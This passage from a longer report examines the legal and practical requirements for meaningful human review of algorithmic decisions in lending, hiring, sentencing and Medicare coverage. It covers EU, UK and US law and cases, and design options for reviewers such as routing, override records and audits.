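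The rights in Article 22 do not apply if a person took a real part in the original decision. Suppose a loan officer reads the repair shop's file, forgets to ask why income fell and refuses the loan. Because a human decided, the owner can't use Article 22 to demand a review, as she could if software alone had refused the loan.

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive closes part of this gap for consumer loans. From 20 November 2026, when member states must apply its rules, a consumer can ask for an explanation, give their views and request a review whenever the credit assessment *involves* automated processing, even if a person made the final decision. The directive does not cover business loans, so it would not help the repair shop.

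### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA left the final decision to lenders, but the German court had found that banks refused the loan "in almost all cases" when a consumer's score was too low. The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

The Court was worried about a gap in people's rights. If SCHUFA had made no decision, it would not have owed the applicant the extra information that the GDPR requires about automated decisions, and the lender did not have that information to give.

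Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how lenders behaved. The Court did not say how often a lender has to follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. Refusal rates are a poor guide to this, as agreement rates were with Dane County's bail judges. If officers at one bank study 100 low-scoring files and refuse 95, and officers at another refuse 95 out of 100 without reading them, the two banks have the same refusal rate. To show the difference, the first bank would need records of what its officers read and asked.

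The ruling could also send applicants to a reviewer who can't help them much. People have a right to human intervention from the organisation that made the automated decision. If that is the credit agency, its staff can correct a wrong entry, but they can't grant the loan and probably know nothing about the shop.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The CJEU held that the customer had a right to an understandable explanation of how the credit agency had used the data to reach its result. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claims that this information is a trade secret, it must give it to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

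This kind of explanation could show the repair shop's owner that the drop in income made the difference and that the parental leave is therefore worth mentioning, but it would not require anyone to excuse the drop.

### The Uber fine

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for decisions that it found were made without human involvement. The investigation began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from CNIL, the French authority that worked with the Dutch authority on the case. Uber's software had suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. Drivers who lost access to their accounts could not earn money through the app.

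The conduct took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since stopped the violations, according to Ravia and Hammer's *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (2026). Uber disputes that the permanent removals were automated, according to Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026). It has also appealed, the law firm Mills & Reeve reports in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026).

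The fine will not settle how much a reviewer has to do, even if it survives the appeal, because the authority found that there was no reviewer. Suppose a driver's ratings fell because he spent a month in a borrowed car with a broken heater. Uber might comply with Article 22 if an employee with the power to keep his account open read the ratings and closed the account without asking about the car. But the company could not just have someone click to approve the closure. The National Law Review warns that routine approval of a system's recommendations is unlikely to be enough.

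Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording it as a list of cases in which companies may automate decisions. The proposal would also let companies rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. A year later, Mills & Reeve still described the article as a right with three exceptions.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act can apply even when a human makes the final decision. It classes systems as high-risk based on how they are used. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants, deciding university admissions and assessing eligibility for public benefits.

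Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that a person can oversee them effectively. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard, override or reverse it. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to the National Law Review, the requirements for these uses will not apply until 2 December 2027.

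An overseer could meet all these requirements without learning anything new about the applicant. At the repair shop's bank, for example, the officer could check that the model was working, confirm that the income figure was correct and accept the 20%. The Act allows an overseer to override a score because of parental leave, but does not require anyone to ask about it. Article 86 gives people affected by many high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

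### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox describes this in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Companies can now automate many more of their significant decisions, as long as they inform people and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

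Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision resulted from profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The Act does not define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations about which cases count.

The intelligence services have a weaker test. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives no human an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence the result. An official who could have intervened but never looked at the file would apparently be enough human involvement under this test, but would not be enough for a bank or employer.

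The ICO fills in the details in draft guidance. In ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM means automated decision-making, meaningful involvement has five elements. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
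- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based

The ICO expects this for every person, so checking a sample of decisions does not count. The last element is the closest to a duty to consider life context, but it covers only what went into the decision, so a reviewer could satisfy it by rereading the recorded income. In 2019, the ICO summarised the regulators' position more broadly, saying that reviewers must also take "other additional factors" into account. The new list is not exhaustive, so it does not rule these factors out.

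Once a company has made an automated decision about someone, that person can ask for a review. The reviewer should then also consider any further information or evidence the person provides, according to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). The company normally has a month to act on the request, or up to three if it is complex. A repair shop owner who sends in proof of parental leave should therefore have it considered, though the answer may come after the rent is due. An owner who doesn't realise that the leave matters may not mention it.

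#### The candidates nobody reads

Some employers think they have a human reviewer when, in the ICO's view, they don't. The ICO writes in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on automated recruitment, that most of the employers it dealt with believed their software only supported decisions. These employers required hiring managers to look at candidates' scores and choose who advanced. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review low-scoring candidates' scores or answers.

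In the ICO's case study, a manager sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. Although trained to review everyone, the manager concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red candidates to have been rejected by the software alone. By the same reasoning, a bank could not defend quick refusals by showing how carefully its officers read the applications they approve.

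The report does not show how common this is across the economy, and the low-scoring candidates might have done no better after a careful reading. But it identifies a problem that average review times would hide. A manager who spends ten minutes on each of 20 green candidates and three seconds on each of 80 red ones averages about two minutes per candidate.

The guidance does not appear to be final. The ICO published the draft for consultation on 31 March 2026 and became the Information Commission on 30 September. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report on advertising, still listed "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products" among the regulator's next steps. The regulator must also produce a statutory code of practice, which was still forthcoming in November, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

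### Risk scores in sentencing

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so a reviewer's duties depend on the kind of decision. For sentencing, the best-known case is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The trial judge referred to his high COMPAS risk scores when sending him to prison. Loomis objected that he could not check the secret formula, that the scores described groups of people, and that they took his sex into account.

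Wisconsin's supreme court upheld the sentence but limited how judges can use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They may help a judge decide whether someone can safely remain in the community, but they must not be the deciding factor. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report that contains the scores must include a warning to the judge about their limits, one of which is that they identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk people.

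The court thought that a sentence determined by a COMPAS score could violate the defendant's right to an individualised sentence. Judges must therefore give reasons other than the score, which requires them to consider the case itself. But those reasons can rest on facts the score already includes. If a defendant has a high score and five earlier convictions, the convictions are a separate legal reason for a long sentence, even though they may also be why the score is high.

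*Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts. The US Constitution sets a stronger requirement for the most severe punishment of children. In *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), the Supreme Court banned mandatory life sentences without parole for people who were under 18 at the time of the crime, so a judge must be able to consider their youth before imposing that sentence.

### Medicare patients

Many older and disabled Americans receive Medicare, the public health programme, through private insurance plans called Medicare Advantage plans. Since 2024, a federal rule (42 CFR 422.101(c)) has required these plans to consider the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes when they decide whether care is medically necessary. Before a plan refuses care on medical grounds, a doctor or another health professional with relevant expertise must review the decision.

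In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare clarified that a plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need nursing home care, but can't end coverage just because the predicted date has arrived. Somebody must first reassess the patient and find that the patient no longer needs that level of care.

Suppose software predicts that a woman with a broken hip will need 17 days in a nursing home, but on day 17 she still can't get out of bed without help. The reviewer has to consider her progress. A reviewer who instead follows the prediction because most similar patients have recovered by then breaks the rule.

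Families of UnitedHealth patients say that something like this happened to their relatives. Their lawsuit, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in November 2023, concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care patients will need after they leave hospital. The families allege that UnitedHealth used it to override doctors' recommendations and refuse care. UnitedHealth denies using the tool to make coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need.

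The complaint alleges that more than 90% of the refusals patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, the company's reviewers missed many mistakes. But we can't infer the tool's overall error rate from the reversal rate, because patients with the strongest cases may have been the most likely to appeal.

In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both rely on documents in which UnitedHealth told patients that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. The remaining claims are therefore mainly about whether the insurer kept that promise, and a court could resolve them without ruling on whether the tool's predictions were accurate.

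### The rules compared

| Rules | When they apply | What the reviewer must be able to do | Duty to consider individual facts | Duty to give reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Change the decision on review | Not stated in the article, but EDPB guidance includes facts the person adds | Yes, an understandable account of how the data led to the result |
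| EU AI Act | High-risk systems, even if a human makes the final decision | Understand, disregard, override or reverse the output | No | Often, if the person asks |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Change the decision on review | Not stated in the Act, but the ICO's draft includes evidence the person adds | Yes, information about the decision |
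| *State v. Loomis* | COMPAS scores at sentencing in Wisconsin | Depart from the score | Yes, other reasons must support the sentence | Yes, the judge explains the sentence |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Decisions on whether care is medically necessary | Apply relevant medical expertise | Yes, including history, notes and the doctor's advice | Yes, specific reasons for a refusal |

### Age and family status

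A reviewer who has to consider someone's circumstances may not be allowed to use all of them. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers both business and consumer loans. Regulation B, which implements it, generally bars lenders from treating applicants differently because of age, sex or marital status, even when doing so would help the applicant.

A loan officer therefore can't use the owner's youth as a reason to approve the repair shop's loan. But the regulation's official commentary allows an officer making an individual judgement to use age to interpret another fact. For example, a young applicant's employment history may be short because they have just started work. The same reasoning would presumably apply to the owner's short credit history. Officers therefore have more freedom than participants had in the large loan experiment, where any use of age counted as discrimination.

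Regulation B lets lenders count age in favour of applicants who are 62 or over. A statistically sound scoring model may also use age, as long as age does not count against these applicants.

Regulation B also forbids lenders to assume that a category of people will have children and lose income as a result. A reviewer who refused the repair shop's loan because new parents generally earn less could violate this rule, whereas one who refused because the shop had no bookings would be relying on its actual business. A bank that, out of sympathy, excuses lost income for mothers on parental leave but not for fathers favours women because of their sex. It can avoid this by excusing income lost when either parent takes leave.

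European law can also stop people from benefiting from an accurate prediction. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the CJEU struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different prices. Young women had often paid less for car insurance because they had fewer accidents as a group. From 21 December 2012, insurers could no longer charge new customers less because they were women.

A risk score can take into account a fact that the human reviewer is not allowed to use directly. A Wisconsin judge may not base a sentence on a defendant's sex, but the Wisconsin court accepted COMPAS's use of sex because it made the predictions more accurate. The court also found that Loomis had not shown that the trial judge relied on his sex.

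## Designing the review

Laws that require a human reviewer leave most of the practical choices to the institution. A bank, for example, has to decide which applications the reviewer sees, what information comes with them, how much time each one gets and who checks the results. Researchers have tested some of these choices, but many sensible recommendations are based on interviews or on reasoning from related evidence.

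| Step | Option | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Software passes uncertain or possibly unfair predictions to a person | Tested on past data, but not with reviewers |
| Routing | Staff and applicants can ask for a manual review | Inferred from interviews |
| Information | Hide protected attributes from people who make decisions | Tested with online participants |
| Information | Show reviewers where the model may be biased | Tested with 48 non-experts |
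| Information | List what the score contains and ask for what it lacks | Inferred |
| Reasons | Record the kind of reason behind each override | Inferred |
| Mercy | Publish rules for common hardships | Inferred |
| Authority and time | Protect time for hard cases and check what bonuses reward | Inferred, partly from interviews |
| Checking | Compare overrides with later outcomes | Researchers have used the method, but any effect on later decisions is inferred |

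### Which cases reach a person

Reading every file takes time, so a bank may let software decide the easy ones. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, studied how this works for German consumer loans of up to about €1 million. They held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 people, ten of whom worked for lenders. The others included debt counsellors and staff from the credit agency SCHUFA and the financial regulator. They used the answers to map who handles an application and what influences those people.

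The banks' software shows a green, yellow or red light. Front-desk advisers help customers fill in the application and generally follow a green or red light. Yellow means the software has no clear recommendation, so the adviser passes the file to a risk analyst, who can consider other facts and decide largely independently. According to HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), which summarises the same project, advisers have no authority over clear cases unless a customer needs an individual solution.

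Some customers have circumstances that the software can miss. One adviser did not expect the bank to offer a mortgage to parents on parental leave, but a colleague found their situation understandable and told the adviser to process the application manually. Another adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment shortly before retiring. The payment easily covered the ten months until his pension started, but the software would have treated him as having no income.

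A yellow light might not have brought either case to a person. The software can give a clear red light because it lacks the relevant fact. Züger and colleagues therefore propose a "special case handling" role for people with the authority to identify cases that don't fit the software and handle them another way.

The study shows that banks make such exceptions, but not whether the exceptions are good decisions. The researchers did not track how the loans turned out, and many of the people they interviewed had a professional interest in the value of human judgement. Some of the exceptions also hurt customers. One adviser complained of colleagues who refused to lend to a sound business because the bank had once had a default in the same industry. A financial researcher had heard of a lender that would refuse a consumer loan because an employee had a bad feeling about it, even if everything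 looked good on paper.

### Software that asks for a second opinion

Software can also flag predictions that may be unfair. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes IFAC, a program that checks an ordinary model's predictions and passes some of them to a person. It mines rules from the predictions to find groups that the model's predictions may disadvantage.

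In *A GUI for the Fair & Explainable Selective Classifier IFAC*, Lenders, Pellungrini and Giannotti give the example of a model that predicts whether people have a high or low income. The model predicted a low income for every white woman who had an associate degree (a two-year US college degree) and worked more than 50 hours a week, but for only 32% of white men with the same degree and hours. The gap of 68 percentage points was large enough for IFAC to mark these women as a group at risk of discrimination.

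The model could still be right about a particular woman in the group, so IFAC also compares her with the most similar people in the data. If four of her five closest matches among white men have a high income, but none of her five closest matches among everyone else do, the difference is 80 percentage points. In the example, IFAC treats a prediction as unfair if the difference is more than 20 points. With only five people on each side, one person's income can change the difference by 20 points, so a reviewer should look at the matches as well as the difference.

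What happens next also depends on how confident the model is:

| | Model is confident | Model is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction seems fair | Keep it | Send it to a reviewer |
| Prediction seems unfair | Send it to a reviewer | Reverse it automatically |

The automatic reversals are the most questionable part of the design. IFAC reverses predictions that are both unfair and uncertain, which Lenders and colleagues reason were probably wrong anyway. It also reverses predictions when it finds more unfair ones than the reviewers can handle. A bank that copied these reversals would change some people's results partly because of a protected attribute, without anyone reading their files. In the US, that could conflict with the fair-lending rules.

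The researchers tested IFAC on US income data and Wisconsin criminal records, and let it hand over 20% of cases. They compared it with a program that handed over only the cases where the model was least certain. On the income data, one type of model was right 78% of the time when it decided every case. Accuracy on the cases the model kept rose to 83% with the comparison program and 80% with IFAC.

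However, the comparison program made the model's mistakes more unequal. The share of high earners whom the model wrongly predicted to have low incomes differed by about 40 percentage points between white men and Black women. With IFAC, the largest gap between groups was about 20 points. On the criminal records, the two programs were equally accurate and IFAC's fairness gains were smaller.

These results leave out the 20% of cases that a reviewer would decide, and a careless or prejudiced reviewer could undo the gains. The researchers illustrate careful review with two Black women in their thirties who worked in management and whose low-income predictions IFAC flagged. Many of the white men IFAC compared with the first woman had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might keep her prediction. The second woman had the same education and hours as the people IFAC compared her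 with, so a reviewer might change her prediction.

It is not known whether real reviewers would notice the difference. Lenders and colleagues list user studies as future work, and the description of IFAC's interface doesn't include one. The interface, a prototype for the income data, highlights in orange where a person differs from each match, but users cannot yet change a decision.

IFAC would probably miss the repair shop too. It treats a prediction as most uncertain when the estimated risk is close to 50%, so a default risk of 20% would count as a fairly confident prediction of repayment. But 20% is a close call for a bank with a 15% cut-off. The bank could fix this by measuring how far each applicant is from its cut-off. An applicant with a 40% risk and an excellent explanation would still look like a clear refusal, though, because the explanation isn't in the data and only the applicant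 or a member of staff can bring it up.

A bank therefore needs both routes, though each has a drawback. If it gets 1,000 applications a week and sends 20% to analysts who spend 20 minutes on each, the reviews will take about 67 hours a week. Reviewing applications only on request may take much less time, but it favours people who know they can ask.

### What the reviewer sees

Many probation officers justified overrides with facts that their risk tool had already scored. A cover sheet listing what the score includes and leaves out could make this mistake less likely. For the repair shop, it would list last year's fall in income and the short credit history as included, and the reason for the fall and the bookings for the coming months as missing. It would then prompt the reviewer to ask the owner about the missing facts. Letting reviewers open the records behind a score is also advisable,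 as this access seems to have helped Allegheny County's screeners catch errors. Both recommendations are inferences.

Banks can also use the application form to collect missing facts. A banking expert told Züger and colleagues that online forms have no free-text field, so customers with unusual circumstances have nowhere to explain them. A bank could add one question, such as "Has anything temporary affected your income in the past year?" The question is easy to add, but reading 1,000 answers at a minute each takes about 17 hours. Some people will also explain themselves badly, so HIIG recommends keeping the option of personal contact.

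Reviewers need to understand the system too. Some of the German bank staff called their software AI, although managers explained that it followed fixed rules. HIIG warns that people who misunderstand a system may accept its recommendations uncritically or doubt them too much, and recommends regular training.

Nakao and colleagues held workshops in which six loan officers and six data scientists from an Italian bank examined 1,000 real loan applications. The data scientists mostly wanted measures that compared groups. The officers also cared about groups, but spent more time on whether each person could afford the loan. Both liked comparing similar applications that had different results, although they didn't understand how the prototype calculated similarity. A display like IFAC's might therefore suit loan officers if it shows which facts make two people similar. Plain language would also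 help, because the officers struggled with technical terms such as "precision".

The review could also show people where the model may be biased. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and Ahmad (2026) asked 48 non-experts to make parole decisions alone, with AI help, and with AI help plus a visual explanation of possible ethnic bias. People showed less bias by sex and ethnicity with the explanation than when they decided alone. But their decisions were only marginally fairer with the explanation than with balanced AI recommendations alone, so the recommendations may account for most of the improvement. A general warning may help even less, since it did not stop professionals from following a biased model in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues.

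A bank might also hide rules that use protected attributes from the officers who make decisions and highlight them for the staff who monitor those officers, as the loan experiment by Berendt and Preibusch suggests. The bank would have to choose whether officers give their own view before they see the score. Giving it first offers some protection from a wrong score but can make a right one less useful.

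### Writing down the reason

A loan officer who overrides a score may have learned a new fact, have a moral reason or distrust the model. The bank should record the reason, because each calls for a different response. If the officer learned a new fact, such as that the borrower's parental leave has ended, the bank can later check how many borrowers with that explanation repaid. If the reason is moral, a manager has to decide whether the bank agrees with it. If the officer distrusts the model because of an error in its data, somebody should correct the error and recalculate every score it affected.

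The officer should also record on the form whether the score already includes the new fact and how much they think the fact changes the risk. An estimate such as "down from 20% to about 12%" is a guess, but the bank can check many such guesses against repayments, which it can't do with a comment like "good applicant".

Berendt and Preibusch make a broader case for such records in *Toward Accountable Discrimination Aware Data Mining*. They base their design proposals on the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires an organisation to follow the law's data protection principles and be able to show that it does. The proposals combine changes to the algorithm, the user interface and people's behaviour, and are meant to make reviewers reflect and avoid unconscious bias. The article's subtitle puts the human "in the Loop — and under the Looking Glass", meaning that somebody should examine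 the reviewer's reasoning as well as the model.

The repair shop's bank, for example, could remove protected attributes from the model, keep them off the officer's screen and ask for a written reason. The loan experiment supports hiding those attributes, but it did not test whether recording reasons makes decisions fairer. The bank's records would also share a weakness of that experiment, because officers could write their reasons after deciding.

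An automatic log can't replace the reviewer's own notes. *Transforming financial documents into credit decisions using explainable artificial intelligence* proposes a lending system that shows the officer the applicant's data, the score and an explanation, then logs everything the officer does. Such a log could show that an officer approved a loan against the score after two minutes, but it would show that the owner had been on parental leave only if the officer wrote it down.

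If only overrides need a written reason, agreeing with the score is the quickest way to finish a file. The bank could balance this by asking for a reason in a random tenth of the cases where the officer agreed. This would take more of the officers' time but would show whether they had read the files.

### Rules for common hardships

A bank can make moral exceptions more consistent by publishing a hardship rule. For instance, it could announce that it will ignore income lost during parental leave if the leave ends within six months of the application.

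Applicants would then know that the leave matters, and their results would depend less on which officer reviewed their file than they do under case-by-case discretion.

The bank can also estimate what a published rule costs. Suppose 100 parents qualify and 18 of them default. With a gain of 15 on each repaid loan and a loss of 85 on each default, the bank loses 300. Its managers can then decide whether the policy is worth that much. When officers make the same exceptions privately, nobody may know that the bank has such a policy or what it costs.

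But a rule excludes people its writers did not think of, such as the woman who closed her shop to care for her dying father. This one would also exclude a parent whose leave ends in seven months. Other applicants may learn to describe their circumstances in the rule's wording.

The bank could use a rule for common hardships and leave the rest to officers' discretion. If officers accepted the same new explanation 20 times in a year, managers could consider adding it to the rule. This seems a reasonable compromise, but it is based on the arguments above, not on a trial.

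Courts can rely less on fixed rules because a judge must weigh hardship against the seriousness of the crime. A sentencing guideline could still list caring for a young child as a relevant factor without specifying how much it should reduce a sentence.

### Time, targets and permission

An officer who is allowed to investigate may not have time. The credit officers who handled requests for easier loan terms decided an average of 46 a day, which leaves about ten minutes for each in an eight-hour day. If six of the files need half an hour, the other 40 get seven and a half minutes each. A bank that wants officers to ask about parental leave should therefore budget for giving them fewer files a day or for having someone else handle the difficult ones.

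Bonuses and promotion criteria can also affect how officers review decisions. Züger and colleagues suggest that officers may become more cautious if promotion depends on accurate forecasts, and take more risks if it depends on how much they lend. Neither target directly rewards officers for making good exceptions to the risk score. An officer judged only on defaults can do well by refusing everyone who looks risky.

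The same researchers point out that staff may also be less willing to depart from a recommendation if they expect serious consequences for one wrong decision. Managers could judge an override by what the officer knew at the time instead of by its outcome, because about one in nine well-researched loans with an 11% risk will still fail.

The bank must also decide which decisions need a supervisor's approval. In Allegheny County, screeners needed approval to close some high-risk cases but not to investigate them. This guards against leaving a child in danger, but it also makes investigation the easier choice. If a loan officer needs a signature to approve a loan against the score but not to refuse one, the bank should expect more refusals. It could instead require a second opinion on any decision against the score for large loans, and on none for small loans.

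Züger and colleagues also recommend making one person responsible for understanding the whole process and explaining it to everyone involved. At the repair shop's bank, that person might discover that analysts keep asking about parental leave because the form has no question about it.

### Auditing 100 exceptions

Suppose the bank looks back at 100 equal-sized loans that its officers approved against the score, and finds that 12 of the borrowers defaulted. This is below the 15% default rate at which the bank would break even. The 88 repaid loans earned 1,320 and the 12 defaults cost 1,020, so these loans made a profit of 300.

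But 100 loans are too few to show that the officers' judgement was good. The 95% confidence interval for the default rate runs from about 7% to 20%. At 7%, exceptions like these would earn the bank 800 per 100 loans, while at 20%, they would lose it 500. If the true rate were 15%, the bank would still see 12 or fewer defaults about a quarter of the time. If the observed rate stayed at 12%, the bank would need about 550 loans before the whole interval fell below 15%.

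Managers may also want to know whether some kinds of exception did better than others:

| Loans approved against the score | Defaults | Default rate | 95% interval | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 12 | 12% | 7% to 20% | +300 |
| 70 because of a new fact | 5 | 7% | 3% to 16% | +550 |
| 30 for a moral reason | 7 | 23% | 12% to 41% | −250 |
| 60 to men | 6 | 10% | 5% to 20% | +300 |
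| 40 to women | 6 | 15% | 7% to 29% | 0 |

The intervals for men and women overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance, so the bank should not tell officers to make fewer exceptions for women because of this audit. The bank should also choose its comparisons in advance, because splitting 100 loans in enough ways will produce a group that seems to do badly.

Recording the reasons makes the audit more useful. The exceptions based on new facts look promising, though their true default rate could still be 15%. The moral exceptions lost 250, but that loss does not make them mistakes if the bank had decided to accept it. Without the recorded reasons, managers would see only the overall profit of 300 and could not tell that profits from one kind of exception might be covering losses from the other.

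This audit covers only approvals, because the bank can't see whether the people it refused would have repaid. But it can check its officers' consistency without waiting for outcomes. If two officers independently review the same 100 files and disagree about 30 of them, many applicants' results depend on which officer reviews their file. At ten minutes a file, the second set of reviews takes about 17 hours.

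The bank could also insert a few test files with a wrong income figure or an obvious explanation that the score doesn't take into account. If officers miss most of them, managers should find out whether the cause was the display, the workload or the training before they blame the officers.

### Evidence before adoption

Even a well-designed review may not justify using a bad score. Ben Green, co-author of the experiment in which risk scores made people more cautious about government loans, argues that policies requiring human oversight can help legitimise flawed tools. People often can't make the corrections these policies rely on, but their presence can still give officials a false sense of security and let agencies and software companies avoid responsibility when a tool causes harm.

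In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people in two experiments to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants thought an algorithm's decisions were less fair than a human's. Overall, this difference disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, and had the final say. Among Black liberals, it only shrank.

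The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed process seem legitimate. Their experiments show that a superficial review can reassure the public, but not that officials adopt worse tools as a result, which is the more serious part of Green's claim.

Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to explain why the algorithm is appropriate and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan. A county, for example, would have to show that its screeners can catch the tool's errors with the information and time they will actually have.

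Human oversight sometimes works. Allegheny County's screeners caught many scores that were too low, and business lenders with more discretion reduced their credit risk. These cases don't undermine Green's proposal, which would allow an agency to rely on oversight if it had evidence of this kind. It is harder to know whether evidence from one place applies to another. Kentucky's judges responded to a recommendation very differently from one county to the next, so a successful trial in one court may be weak evidence that oversight would work in a neighbouring one.

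A stronger objection is that the proposal requires evidence for new tools but not for the unaided human decisions they would replace. Formulas have usually predicted at least as well as people, so a long delay could leave applicants and defendants with worse decisions. Requiring a comparison of both would be fairer. The agency would also have to state its goal, since a tool that predicts arrests well may still lead to sentences that judges consider too harsh.

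Some of the evidence can come only from real use, so an agency can start with a limited trial, as Dane County did when it gave judges the risk score in only about half of cases. A bank could test its review process the same way, by randomly giving some officers the new cover sheet and more time, then comparing their decisions with those of the other officers. Before the trial, the bank should decide what result would make it abandon the process, because managers who have already paid for the software may be reluctant to do so afterwards.
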